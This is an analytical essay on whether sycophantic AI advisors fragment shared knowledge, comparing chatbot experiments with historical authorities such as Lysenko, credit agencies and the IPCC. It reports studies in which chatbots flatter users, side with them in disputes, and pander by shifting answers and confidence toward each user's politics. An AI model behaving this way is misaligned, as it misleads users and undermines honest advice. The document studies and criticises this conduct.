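Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read an AI's reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already reported the first and third experiments in a preprint of the same title. The table compares people whose AI sided with them to those whose AI didn't.

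| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the tone nor the label made a significant difference to these results, so labeling an answer as AI-written would probably not protect anyone. People also rated the approving AI as better and more trustworthy. In the preprint's two experiments, they said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants described the critical AI that way.

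The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery, though, because the researchers had instructed the other chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference in results must therefore come from that chatbot's condemnation. Without a group that talked to a neutral AI or to none, we can't tell how much.

### Experiments on politics

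*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included control groups. Across three experiments, 3,285 people discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions. By Iyer's account, the agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o with no special instructions had no significant effect on extremity.

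These are small effects from brief conversations, and PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* notes that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. It is more worrying that people preferred the agreeing chatbots and regarded them as unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased.

The third experiment tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts made attitudes more extreme, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot that doesn't flatter its users could therefore still polarize them by giving them one-sided facts.

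A calculation shows why one-sided facts are so effective. Suppose there are ten equally strong facts about gun control, five on each side, and each one should change a person's odds by a factor of 1.5. Someone who starts at 50% and hears all ten ends at 50%. If a chatbot tells her only the five that favour her side, her odds rise by a factor of 1.5^5, or about 7.6, and she ends at 88%. Every fact was true and she weighed each one correctly, but she wrongly assumed that the chatbot hadn't chosen them to suit her.

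*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that people who received an unbiased sample of evidence found the correct answer five times as often. It also reports that a model's default behaviour inflated people's confidence about as much as deliberate sycophancy did. This differs from Rathje's result for the default GPT-4o, perhaps because people in one study were looking for a correct answer, while those in the other were discussing a policy on which most people already have a view.

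Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss three policies with GPT-5.4-mini under one of the four sets of instructions. The policies were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default (3.73 against 4.26 on a five-point scale) and were less satisfied with it (3.76 against 4.41). But participants changed their opinion ratings in 36% to 39% of discussions whichever version they used. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, against 4% with the default, although this result was statistically borderline.

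The study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed effects as small as Rathje's. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, so people may have disliked its tone rather than its honesty. If so, a provider could perhaps make a model both accurate and well liked by training it to disagree more kindly.

### Whether a competitive market supplies advisors that agree

People seem to prefer news outlets that confirm their views, so competing outlets cater to those views. By the same argument, competing AI companies will supply advisors that affirm their users. Shulman gave evidence for and against this in his 80,000 Hours interview.

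People may not choose flattering AI advisors over honest ones, because almost nobody wants open propaganda. Even the Soviet party's newspaper was called *Pravda* ("truth"). If people can clearly tell which AI is honest, Shulman expects them to prefer it, other things being equal. He thinks many readers of The New York Times enjoy having their views flattered but also value reporting that seems rigorous. But people who follow politics closely often do so because they enjoy cheering for their team, and it hurts them to hear that the team is wrong.

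Shulman thinks a product could satisfy both wishes if it gave its users an excuse, which he calls a fig leaf. For example, a believer who takes it as certain that his religion is true may notice that supposedly honest AIs weaken people's faith, and ask for an AI that will help him keep his. This AI would have to reason normally about whether a program will run, but differently about religion. One of its first jobs would be to stop him from thinking about how it was set up.

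AI would also make such products much cheaper. Very few scientists will argue that the Earth is only a few thousand years old, so creationists struggle to find expert spokespeople. An AI could write as many polished, consistent arguments for them as they wanted.

Wiblin thought only a minority would want this, since most people he knows would hate to be cut off from contrary evidence, and many people don't care much about politics or religion. Shulman hoped so too. His best guess was that people would largely converge on the truth about factual questions, but he thought AI would make things either much better or much worse than they are now.

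The experiments partly support the argument from demand. Rathje's participants already saw the agreeing chatbot as unbiased, so a provider may not even need to disguise its bias. But Naveed and Fain's participants did not rate the two deliberately sycophantic versions higher than the default, so competition may keep chatbots agreeable without making them increasingly so. Users can also object to flattery when it is obvious, though one-sided facts are much harder to notice. Cheng and colleagues say the flattering GPT-4o update met with a public backlash.

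### Rival communities with their own AIs

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting and AI, imagines where this could lead in a short piece of speculative fiction set in 2028. Supporters of Donald Trump mostly use one reasoning system, the far left uses another, and people in the middle use a third, whose views resemble a fairly ordinary citizen's. A fourth system is the most accurate, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and its conclusions are controversial. Hardly anyone outside hedge funds and a few academic fields cares that it wins the evaluations. The Trump supporters' system becomes very good at making its users distrust the fourth system.

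People then let their AIs bet against one another. The accurate system wins at first, but its lead shrinks. Everyone's short-term decisions improve because the bets expose bad forecasts, but beliefs that no bet can settle drift further apart. The systems begin to compete for uncommitted people, who are easier to convince than believers in another system. In the end, most people are permanently attached to one system or another, and the systems trade with one another on their behalf.

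In this story, testing the AIs on checkable questions doesn't bring people together on questions that can't be checked. That is plausible, for the same reasons that an AI's record in mathematics is weak evidence about its judgment in ethics. The permanent attachment is more doubtful, because it requires AIs that can keep their users for decades against every rival. Experiments so far have found shifts of a few points after one conversation, and nobody has yet measured the effect of years of daily use.

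Chatbots built for one political side already exist, but they don't much resemble the ones Gooen describes. Even Gab's supposedly conservative Arya often argued only for the left, so a consistently partisan AI could be harder to make than the argument from demand implies.

There is also little direct evidence that many people want one. The most popular chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, don't advertise a political side. The split between Grok's and Perplexity's fact-check users on X shows some sorting by party, but these users are a small and unusual group. Rathje's participants chose a chatbot that agreed with them, but they weren't choosing between party brands.

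### Whether mainstream chatbots tell both sides the same thing

The same chatbot can tell different people different things. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play five kinds of American, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The simulated users never stated their ideology outright. Each could be confrontational, curious or sympathetic, and the researchers repeated every combination 100 times.

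*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, most of all with the extreme characters. They also recommended different news sources to different characters and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The differences in confidence are the clearest sign of a problem, because how certain a fact is doesn't depend on the politics of the person asking. Agreeing with a user isn't always pandering, because some claims are well supported, such as the claim that American elections are generally secure.

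The simulated users had instructions to persuade the chatbot and to stop only when they succeeded or gave up. Most real people don't argue like this, so the study probably overstates how much chatbots shift toward users' views in ordinary use.

John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, which used tens of thousands of survey answers about policy and society to test how chatbots shape political conversations. As quoted by The Living Library, he says Grok nudges people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudge them towards the centre-left. He also says all four draw hardliners on both sides away from extreme beliefs, even when the chatbot knows the user's politics. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis questionable at best by the standards of social science, so the exact results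 need confirmation.

The two findings can both be true. Put political positions on a scale from 0 to 10. Let x be the user's position, c the position a chatbot takes with someone whose views it doesn't know, and s how closely it follows the user:

answer = c + s · (x − c)

If s is 0, everyone gets the same answer. If s is 1, people hear their own opinion back, and if it is above 1, they hear a more extreme version of it. If c is 5 and s is 0.25, a user at 1 gets an answer at 4, and a user at 9 gets one at 6. Burn-Murdoch would see two people nudged towards the centre, and Bisbee and colleagues would see a chatbot that changes its answer to suit the user. If both users adopted what they heard, the distance between them would fall from 8 to 2, but they would still lack the shared answer that a source with s = 0 would give them.

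### How many providers it takes

The same formula shows why counting providers is a poor way to predict fragmentation. In each row of the table, one group of users starts at 1 and another at 9.

| Providers | Does the answer follow the user? | Who uses which | Average distance between what the groups hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, centred on 5 | No | Everyone uses it | 0 |
| One, centred on 5 | Closely (s = 0.75) | Everyone uses it | 6 |
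| Two, centred on 3 and 7 | No | Each group uses the one nearer its views | 4 |
| Two, centred on 3 and 7 | No | Both groups use both equally | 0 |
| Ten, centred between 4.5 and 5.5 | No | Any pattern | At most 1 |

A single provider can fragment a society if its chatbot follows each user's opinions closely. Two providers can do the same if they disagree and people choose between them by party, while ten may do little harm. One shared oracle therefore guarantees common ground only if it gives everyone the same answer to the same factual question. Commercial pressure works against this. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference", which is a good reason to vary a chatbot's manner but not the facts it gives.

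A distance of zero isn't always desirable either. Ten providers that never disagreed could all be making the same mistake, and people with different values should sometimes get different advice. Disagreement between providers is useful when the same people see both answers, because they can then see that the question needs more checking. It does the most damage when each group sees only its own provider's answer. Chatbot conversations are also private, so even two people who got the same answer don't know that they did.

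Auditors could measure this directly by asking each major chatbot the same factual questions from accounts with different political histories, then publishing how far the answers differ between accounts and between providers.

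## Unequal access to good AI advice

Two people may also get different answers because one is using a better AI. If a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit, the tenant might ask a free chatbot whether that is legal, while the landlord pays for a stronger model that finds an exception in the law. If everyone used one free oracle, both would get the same answer. With many competing tools, people with money can buy the best ones, and people with education and spare time will probably use them better. Tools for distributed judgment are also harder to use than an oracle, because users have to weigh the evidence themselves.

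Equal access to advice is a real advantage of a shared oracle, but only if the oracle is free and the same for everybody. A single provider could also sell a weak version cheaply and a strong one at a high price, with no competitor to undercut it. How much the inequality matters depends on the question. A tenant loses nothing if her landlord gets better advice than she does about fluoride, but she may lose her deposit if he gets better advice in a dispute over it.

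### Who gets which AI

ChatGPT's free and cheap plans carry ads, and companies sell models of very different strength under similar names. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 156, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scores 149 and GPT-5.4 nano 146. The gap between GPT-5.4 and its mini version is almost as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight months apart. The scores are uncertain by several points and are for models rather than subscription plans, so they don't show exactly what a free user gets.

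Some organisations also get new models before everyone else. In September 2026, OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI promised Astra to users of its main paid plans within days. A few days' head start could matter a good deal to an investment fund, though it hardly matters in a dispute over a deposit.

Language is another source of inequality. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that people use AI less in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little digital text, even after adjusting for GDP and internet access. Better models can change this. JC's *Revolução da IA acelera em ritmo desigual* (2026) reports that AI accuracy on Japanese professional exams rose from about 50% to over 90%, and that Japan was among the countries where use grew fastest. But Japan is a rich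 market, and companies have less commercial reason to improve AI in Malawi's languages. Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026) reports that LINGUA Africa, an initiative for African languages backed by Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org, has $5.5 million.

About 2 billion people are offline, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. They make up 24% of the world's population, but only 3% of the population lives out of reach of at least a 3G network, so at most one offline person in eight lacks a signal. Cost is a larger obstacle. A basic mobile data plan costs 1.2% of average income in the median country, but 6.1% in the median least developed country. A chatbot's written answer takes only a few kilobytes, so slow networks matter less than the price of a phone and a connection.

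| | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 93% | 32% |
| People who own a mobile phone | Over 95% | 57% |
| People within reach of 5G | 86% | 4% |
| Working-age people who use generative AI | 28.8% | 16.2% |

The first three rows compare ITU's high-income and low-income countries. The last row compares the Global North with the Global South, a much broader group than the low-income countries. It uses Microsoft estimates for the second quarter of 2026, reported in Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The gap in AI use grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points in three months, but the North's rate stayed at about 1.8 times the South's. Microsoft bases these figures on data from its own products and adjusts them for differences in devices and internet access, so they are probably less reliable where few people use its software.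 The gap is wider in the poorest countries. World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that they account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use.

Income explains only part of the difference in AI use between countries. In the first quarter of 2026, 31.3% of working-age Americans used AI, which put the United States 21st in the world, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). Nairametrics cites a World Bank finding that formal businesses in Nigeria use AI about as much as American ones. Low use doesn't always mean poor access, since many Americans could use a chatbot but choose not to.

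### When the same AI helps some people and hurts others

Equal access may not give people equal benefits. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave a random selection of them an AI business assistant based on GPT-4.

The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But the assistant made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10% worse, and it may have made those that had been doing well perform over 15% better. If a weak shop earned 100 and a strong one 200, they would end up with about 90 and 230, so free advice would widen the gap from 100 to 140.

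The two groups chose to follow different advice, though they seem to have asked similar questions and received similar answers. For example, the assistant might tell a struggling shopkeeper to cut her prices, advertise and find cheaper suppliers. If she only cuts her prices, because that is easiest, she may lose money, even though the advice as a whole could have worked.

This is one trial in one country, and subgroup results are less certain than results for the whole sample. GPT-4 is also old. Its first version scores 126 on Epoch's index, compared with 158 for GPT-5.5. Owners might get fewer bad suggestions from a newer model, or more questions about their business first. But if the harm came from how owners chose among suggestions, a more capable model might not prevent it.

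Otis and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which AI improved people's performance on well-defined writing tasks. Someone who asks for a letter can judge it by reading it, but a shopkeeper may wait months to learn whether a new price was a mistake. The weaker research teams in the simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues may likewise have kept a small benefit from AI because they could reject any advice that didn't raise their score. AI advice may therefore help weaker users most where they can quickly check the result.

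A defender of oracles could argue that the struggling owners would have done better with a single recommendation and no choice to make, while a defender of tools could reply that the assistant should have helped them test each idea cheaply before they committed to it. The experiment tested neither approach, and a direct comparison of the two would be useful.

### Why rival institutions may need AI at the same time

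Unequal access among institutions could do more harm than unequal access among shopkeepers. In his essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden expects AI companies and governments to have a big advantage when AI first becomes able to do most human work, because they will have access to the best models. He would like good AI advice to become widely available quickly. If the advice is powerful enough, he thinks it could be essential that AI companies, governments and opposition parties get it at about the same time, so that each can check what the others do with it.

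A government might use AI to draft a 1,000-page budget that hides a favour to its donors. An opposition party with an equally good AI could find the favour before the vote. If the party got that AI six months later, it would find the favour only after the budget had become law. Because software is cheap to copy, AI could even make such contests fairer than they are now, when a government can consult thousands of civil servants and an opposition party perhaps a few dozen researchers.

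How soon others need access to a newer model depends on the task. Checking is often easier than drafting, so a party with a slightly older model may still find a favour hidden in a bill. That would be harder if the government's model were much better at hiding it, or if parliament had only two days to read the bill.

A company also has good reasons not to give everyone its best model at once. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. A company could reduce the danger by letting opposition parties use the model on its own servers and blocking requests for help with hacking. But the company would then decide which parties got access and when, and could favour the one that promised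 it lighter regulation. It would also still have the model before anyone else.

### What open-weight models offer

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so a party or newspaper doesn't need a company's permission to use one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of about three months.

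To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, researchers find when a closed model first reached an open model's score. The result is not an estimate of how soon open models will match today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a similar calculation with a different index. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had scored 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then was Claude Fable 5, at 60.

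Four months may be too optimistic. Epoch found that open models lagged by six to seven months on cybersecurity and about seven on a test of reasoning from photos of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. Four to eight months seems a reasonable estimate. A newspaper investigating old contracts could tolerate that delay, but many election campaigns are shorter than that.

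A small institution also needs a computer that can run the model. Software usually stores each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes of memory. Storing each parameter less precisely, in half a byte, reduces this to 35 gigabytes but can make the answers worse. Even at half a byte each, the 235 billion parameters of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B need almost 120 gigabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card has. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for such a card trail the best AI by up to a year. An institution that can't afford better hardware is therefore likely to be more than the estimated four months behind, unless it rents a larger machine.

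It will also need someone to install the model, keep it secure and replace it when a better one comes out. To answer questions about local matters, the model needs software that finds the right documents. Staff should then test the whole system on questions whose answers they know, including some where the model's maker might have slanted its answers. In Epoch's data, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a downloaded copy can keep its censorship, as DeepSeek's R1 did. The censorship probably won't affect a council's questions about fluoride, but it could affect a newspaper's coverage of Taiwan.

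### What a public model costs and who uses it

Governments can also pay for an open model and let everyone use it, as Switzerland did with Apertus. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, estimate that the computing for Apertus would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial prices, or about $4 to $11 per Swiss resident. This excludes the wages of about 20 researchers who worked on it for six months and some 80 others who spent less time on it. Switzerland also already had a suitable supercomputer, which most countries don't.

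The first version of Apertus, released in September 2025, was much weaker than the best commercial models. On MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, it answered 69.6% of questions correctly, while GPT-5 got more than 92%, so Apertus made about four times as many mistakes. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, put it around two years behind the best American models, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Part of the gap comes from the project's principles. For instance, the developers removed more than 2.5 million documents because website owners did not want AI trained on them.

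Version 1.5, from July 2026, is better. Liip, an agency that tested it in a chatbot answering questions about the city of Zurich, found its answers more useful and more likely to indicate when it lacked information. But it still did worse than commercial models at keeping to what its sources supported, which is a serious weakness in an advisor. The chatbot gave a wrong figure for Zurich's population, partly because the search software had missed the most recent source. Liip hasn't yet used the model for clients.

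After a year, Apertus had four million downloads, but downloads are a poor measure of use because one person can download a model many times and never run it. It also had at least 70 known uses outside the project, most of them specialised. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive documents with Apertus, and the Basel news site Bajour runs it in its own newsroom. According to CSCS (2026), the Swiss national supercomputing centre, Bajour's journalists use it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Bajour's readers benefit from this even if they never use AI themselves, so a plural system may not need to give every citizen an equally good tool.

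Apertus may help most with languages that commercial models serve badly. Its developers trained it on text in about 1,800 languages, with 40% of the text not in English. *Apertus* (2026) claims that the model matches or beats comparable open-weight models on multilingual tests. AI Singapore, a government programme, has adapted it for Southeast Asian languages. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends a similar approach, advising poorer countries to adapt existing AI to their needs without becoming more dependent on any single supplier. Adapting a model like Apertus would cost these countries far less than training one.

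Anyone can use Apertus for free through a non-profit website, the Public AI Inference Utility, which runs on computing power donated by companies and governments. Sanders and Schneier report that the site may later try advertising, charges for use and premium subscriptions. If it does, Apertus could have the same price tiers as ChatGPT. A government that wants everyone to have the same public advisor would have to pay to train the model and then pay every year to answer people's questions.

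## What earlier central authorities on knowledge show

A public AI advisor would not be the first source of knowledge that a state paid for and wanted everyone to believe. Governments, churches and markets have often given one institution the last word on a subject, and we know how several of those arrangements turned out. Five questions make them easier to compare:

- Who paid for the authority?
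- Did people have to use it?
- Could rivals publish a different answer?
- Could people check its claims against what happened later?
- How did it correct its mistakes?

### Lysenko and Soviet biology

The agronomist Trofim Lysenko made his name in the late 1920s with vernalization, chilling the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring. He claimed that it would greatly increase yields. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) reports that leading breeders thought the idea promising and advised thorough tests. Instead, the Soviet government ordered its immediate use in 1931. By 1935 the technique had proved very laborious and sometimes harmful, because fewer of the treated seeds germinated, and Lysenko blamed enemies for the problems.

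Lysenko's promises suited a leadership whose forced collectivisation had wrecked farming. Geneticists said they could breed new crop varieties in four to five years, and Lysenko said he could do it in two to three. He also denied that genes existed and taught that plants pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives, which Stalin believed too. The state kept promoting him because it liked his answers, much as users reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

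Between 1936 and 1938 the authorities shot 12 of the 52 full members of the Soviet agricultural academy. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's most prominent geneticist, who had built a unique seed collection, starved to death in prison in 1943. But biologists went on teaching genetics and criticising Lysenko until August 1948, when the academy held a week-long meeting. Stalin had approved the meeting and personally reviewed Lysenko's speech. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing remarks, printed in Lysenko (1948), *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science*, Lysenko announced that "the Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it". Three of the eight who had defended genetics recanted at once, and all but one eventually did.

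The resolution in the USSR Academy of Sciences' *Party Control of Science-Genetics* (1948) followed on 26 August. It removed senior biologists from key posts and shut laboratories that worked on genetics. Borinskaya and colleagues quote a count of 127 university and college teachers, 66 of them professors, who lost their jobs that autumn alone.

Anyone could have checked Lysenko's claims by weighing the harvest. He promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare from a branching variety, when ordinary wheat gave 700 to 800. But people can't use a failed harvest to correct a mistake if those who weigh it can't publish the result. Agricultural workers wrote to the Party to complain, and in 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's domination. The signatories included the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, whom the government could hardly dismiss.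 Lysenko lost the presidency of the academy, but Nikita Khrushchev kept him as a personal advisor. Genetics returned to Soviet schools only after Khrushchev fell in 1964, almost thirty years after vernalization had failed.

The correction depended on people Lysenko couldn't reach. Geneticists abroad kept working, and the discovery of the double helix in 1953 made his ideas look absurd even to people outside biology. Some Soviet breeders pretended to agree with him. Pavel Luk'ianenko, for example, had bred a rust-resistant, high-yielding wheat by genetic methods, then told the 1948 meeting that he had followed Lysenko's school. The Party also planned a session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, but dropped it because nuclear research mattered to the military. It seems to have tolerated unwelcome science where failure would have harmed it most.

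Most Soviet biologists didn't believe Lysenko but obeyed because they feared arrest. The case is therefore much more relevant to an AI advisor that a government imposes by force than to one that people choose to consult.

### The Index of Prohibited Books

The Catholic Church published the first Roman Index of forbidden books in 1559 and did not give up the Index until 1966. From the start, though, banned books still circulated because printers in Protestant cities sold them. Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, used the Index as a guide to which books to collect.

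Even Catholic readers followed the Index unevenly. In 1616 Rome suspended Copernicus's book on the motion of the Earth until it was corrected, and in 1620 it issued the corrections for owners to write into their copies. The historian Owen Gingerich later examined hundreds of surviving copies and found that most owners in Italy had made the changes, but few elsewhere had. The Church dropped its general ban on books about a moving Earth in 1758, yet Copernicus's book stayed on the Index until the 1835 edition. The Church had a procedure for correcting the Index, but it could take two centuries, so the length of time an authority has lasted is poor evidence that it gets things right.

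### Credit rating agencies before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. The highest rating is AAA. Three American companies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, have long supplied most of the ratings that investors use.

Many investors had to use credit rating agencies whether or not they agreed with them. American regulators first restricted banks' purchases of poorly rated bonds in the 1930s. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from agencies it recognised, and other regulators adopted similar rules. Investors had once paid for the agencies' manuals, but from around 1970 the agencies began to charge the companies and banks that issued the bonds. Bond issuers therefore chose and paid the agencies whose ratings investors relied on.

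In the years before 2008, the most profitable ratings were for securities that banks made from mortgages. A bank pooled thousands of mortgages and divided the pool into slices, called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, so the top one was safe unless many borrowers defaulted at the same time.

The safety of a mortgage pool's top tranche depends on whether borrowers default independently. Consider a pool of 100 mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and a top tranche that loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, that happens about once in 1,200 cases. Now suppose there is a one in ten chance of a national fall in house prices, and that each borrower's chance of default is 37% if prices fall and 7% if they don't. Each borrower still has a 10% chance of default overall. But about 37 of the 100 default in a downturn, so the top tranche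 loses money in about one case in ten overall. For the same reason, a majority of voters is unreliable when they all read the same leaflet.

In June 2010, Phil Angelides, chairman of the official inquiry into the crisis, said that Moody's had given its AAA rating to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, more than 30 every working day (Angelides, 2010, *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides*). Those securities were worth $869 billion, and 83% were later downgraded. Only four American corporations had an AAA rating from Moody's when he spoke. He also said that Moody's revenue from rating complex instruments had grown by 523% between 1998 and 2007. According to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the combined annual revenue of the three largest rating agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly through such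 work.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors "blindly relied" on the rating agencies. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a large position in highly rated mortgage securities would not have caught his attention. For him, the rating had replaced every other reason, which is what Lackey fears from preemption. Angelides also mentions a 2006 report by Moody's own economics business on the dangers of the overheated housing market, a good warning that the company's ratings didn't reflect.

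The correction was sudden. Moody's began its mass downgrades in July 2007, when house prices had fallen only about 4% from their peak. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that in 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of structured finance, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. Many holders of AAA tranches eventually got most of their money back despite the downgrades. But an investor whose rules required a AAA rating might have to sell after a downgrade, at the same time as everyone else with the same rule. In 2010 Congress told regulators to take credit ratings out of their rules, but issuers still pay for most ratings.

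Ratings were only one of many causes of the crisis. The inquiry also blamed heavy borrowing, weak regulators and reckless management. In his opening remarks at a hearing, its chairman argued the case against Moody's more than he weighed it, but the downgrades are not in dispute.

### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It does no research of its own. Every few years its authors read what others have published about the climate and judge how much of it holds up. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by a body that the world's science academies created, describes how this works:

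1. Representatives of 194 governments agree on the outline and elect the scientists who lead the work.
2. Those leaders choose authors for each chapter from people whom governments, observer organisations and other experts have nominated.
3. Scientific experts comment on the first full draft. The same experts and the governments then comment on the second.
4. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments, but the authors have the final say on their chapter.
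5. Governments approve the Summary for Policymakers, going through it with the authors line by line until nobody objects.

More than a thousand scientists write and review the reports without pay. The governments that cover the other costs include oil exporters and low-lying islands, which want very different answers. No government has to act on the reports, and anyone may publish a different view.

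Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to reject a sentence later, because its own delegates accepted it. It also lets politicians remove material. In 2014 the full report included charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, but governments removed them from the summary. Approval can also be unanimous even when some people aren't convinced. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophical paper on AI and misinformation, cites Alfred Moore's point that experts who still disagree may accept a consensus for practical reasons, if they think their objections got a fair hearing. A summary approved this way shows what nearly 200 governments were willing to accept, which is useful to know but weaker evidence than 200 independent judgments would be.

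The IPCC's best-known mistake was in the Asia chapter of its 2007 report, which gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the same rate. That date was far too early. According to Scientific American, the claim rested on material that had not been peer reviewed. IPCC rules allowed such sources if authors assessed them critically and flagged them, but the InterAcademy Council found few flags in the report. The IPCC can't simply ban these sources, because a good deal of the evidence on ways to limit climate change comes from companies and agencies. In the assessment before the 2007 one, journal articles made up 84% of the references on physical science but only 36% of those on limiting climate change.

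Experts and governments had submitted 1,553 comments on the chapter on Asia. Some concerned the glaciers, and the authors didn't consider them adequately. The review's chairman, Harold Shapiro, said the error "did dent the credibility of the process", according to The Independent. The Hindu points out that the governments' own checks had also failed. The IPCC acknowledged the mistake in January 2010, almost three years after publication.

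The InterAcademy Council also found that, in the summary on the impacts of climate change, authors had attached "high confidence" to statements with little evidence behind them, and to others so vague that hardly anything could have refuted them. Chatbots do this too, and it is harder to catch than a wrong date. A Dutch government agency that checked the same part of the assessment found errors but concluded that the key findings stood.

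Science News' *Academies recommend that IPCC make changes* lists some of the academies' recommendations, including term limits for the IPCC's top officials and an executive committee that could act between annual meetings. The IPCC has since created such a committee and adopted a written procedure for reported errors, a conflict-of-interest policy and clearer guidance on uncertainty. But the academies had asked for three independent members on the committee, including people from outside climate science, and the IPCC filled it with its own office-holders.

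People can also check the IPCC's projections, though it takes decades. In 1990 it projected that the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade under business as usual, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5. Warming since then has been roughly 0.2°C per decade, at the bottom of the range. Part of the gap arose because emissions of some gases grew more slowly than the scenario assumed, so the comparison is an imperfect test of the projection.

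### The US Congressional Budget Office

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, during a struggle with President Nixon over spending, because it didn't want to depend on the White House for its figures. CBO estimates what bills would cost and how the federal budget would develop under current law. It makes no policy recommendations. The leaders of the House and the Senate appoint its director to a four-year term.

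Both parties complain about CBO but keep using it, partly because Congress's budget rules require cost estimates. Every majority also expects to be in the minority one day, when it will want estimates that its opponents didn't write. CBO has also disappointed the people who appointed its directors. In 1994, when Democrats controlled Congress, it said the premiums in President Clinton's health plan belonged in the federal budget, which made the plan look much more like a government takeover. In 2017, under a director Republicans had chosen, it estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026.

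CBO regularly publishes reviews comparing its past forecasts with the outcomes and with White House and private forecasts. It has usually been about as accurate as the others. This suggests that its considerable authority comes less from superior knowledge than from everyone using the same figure and knowing who produced it.

Some of CBO's projections were very far off. In January 2001 it projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011, but the government ran deficits of about $6 trillion. Most of the difference came from laws that Congress passed afterwards, such as tax cuts and spending on wars, which CBO's projections leave out by design because they assume existing law. In early 2021 CBO expected inflation of about 2% that year, but prices rose by about 7%. Most private forecasters made much the same mistake, so comparing CBO's forecast with theirs would not have revealed the error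 in advance.

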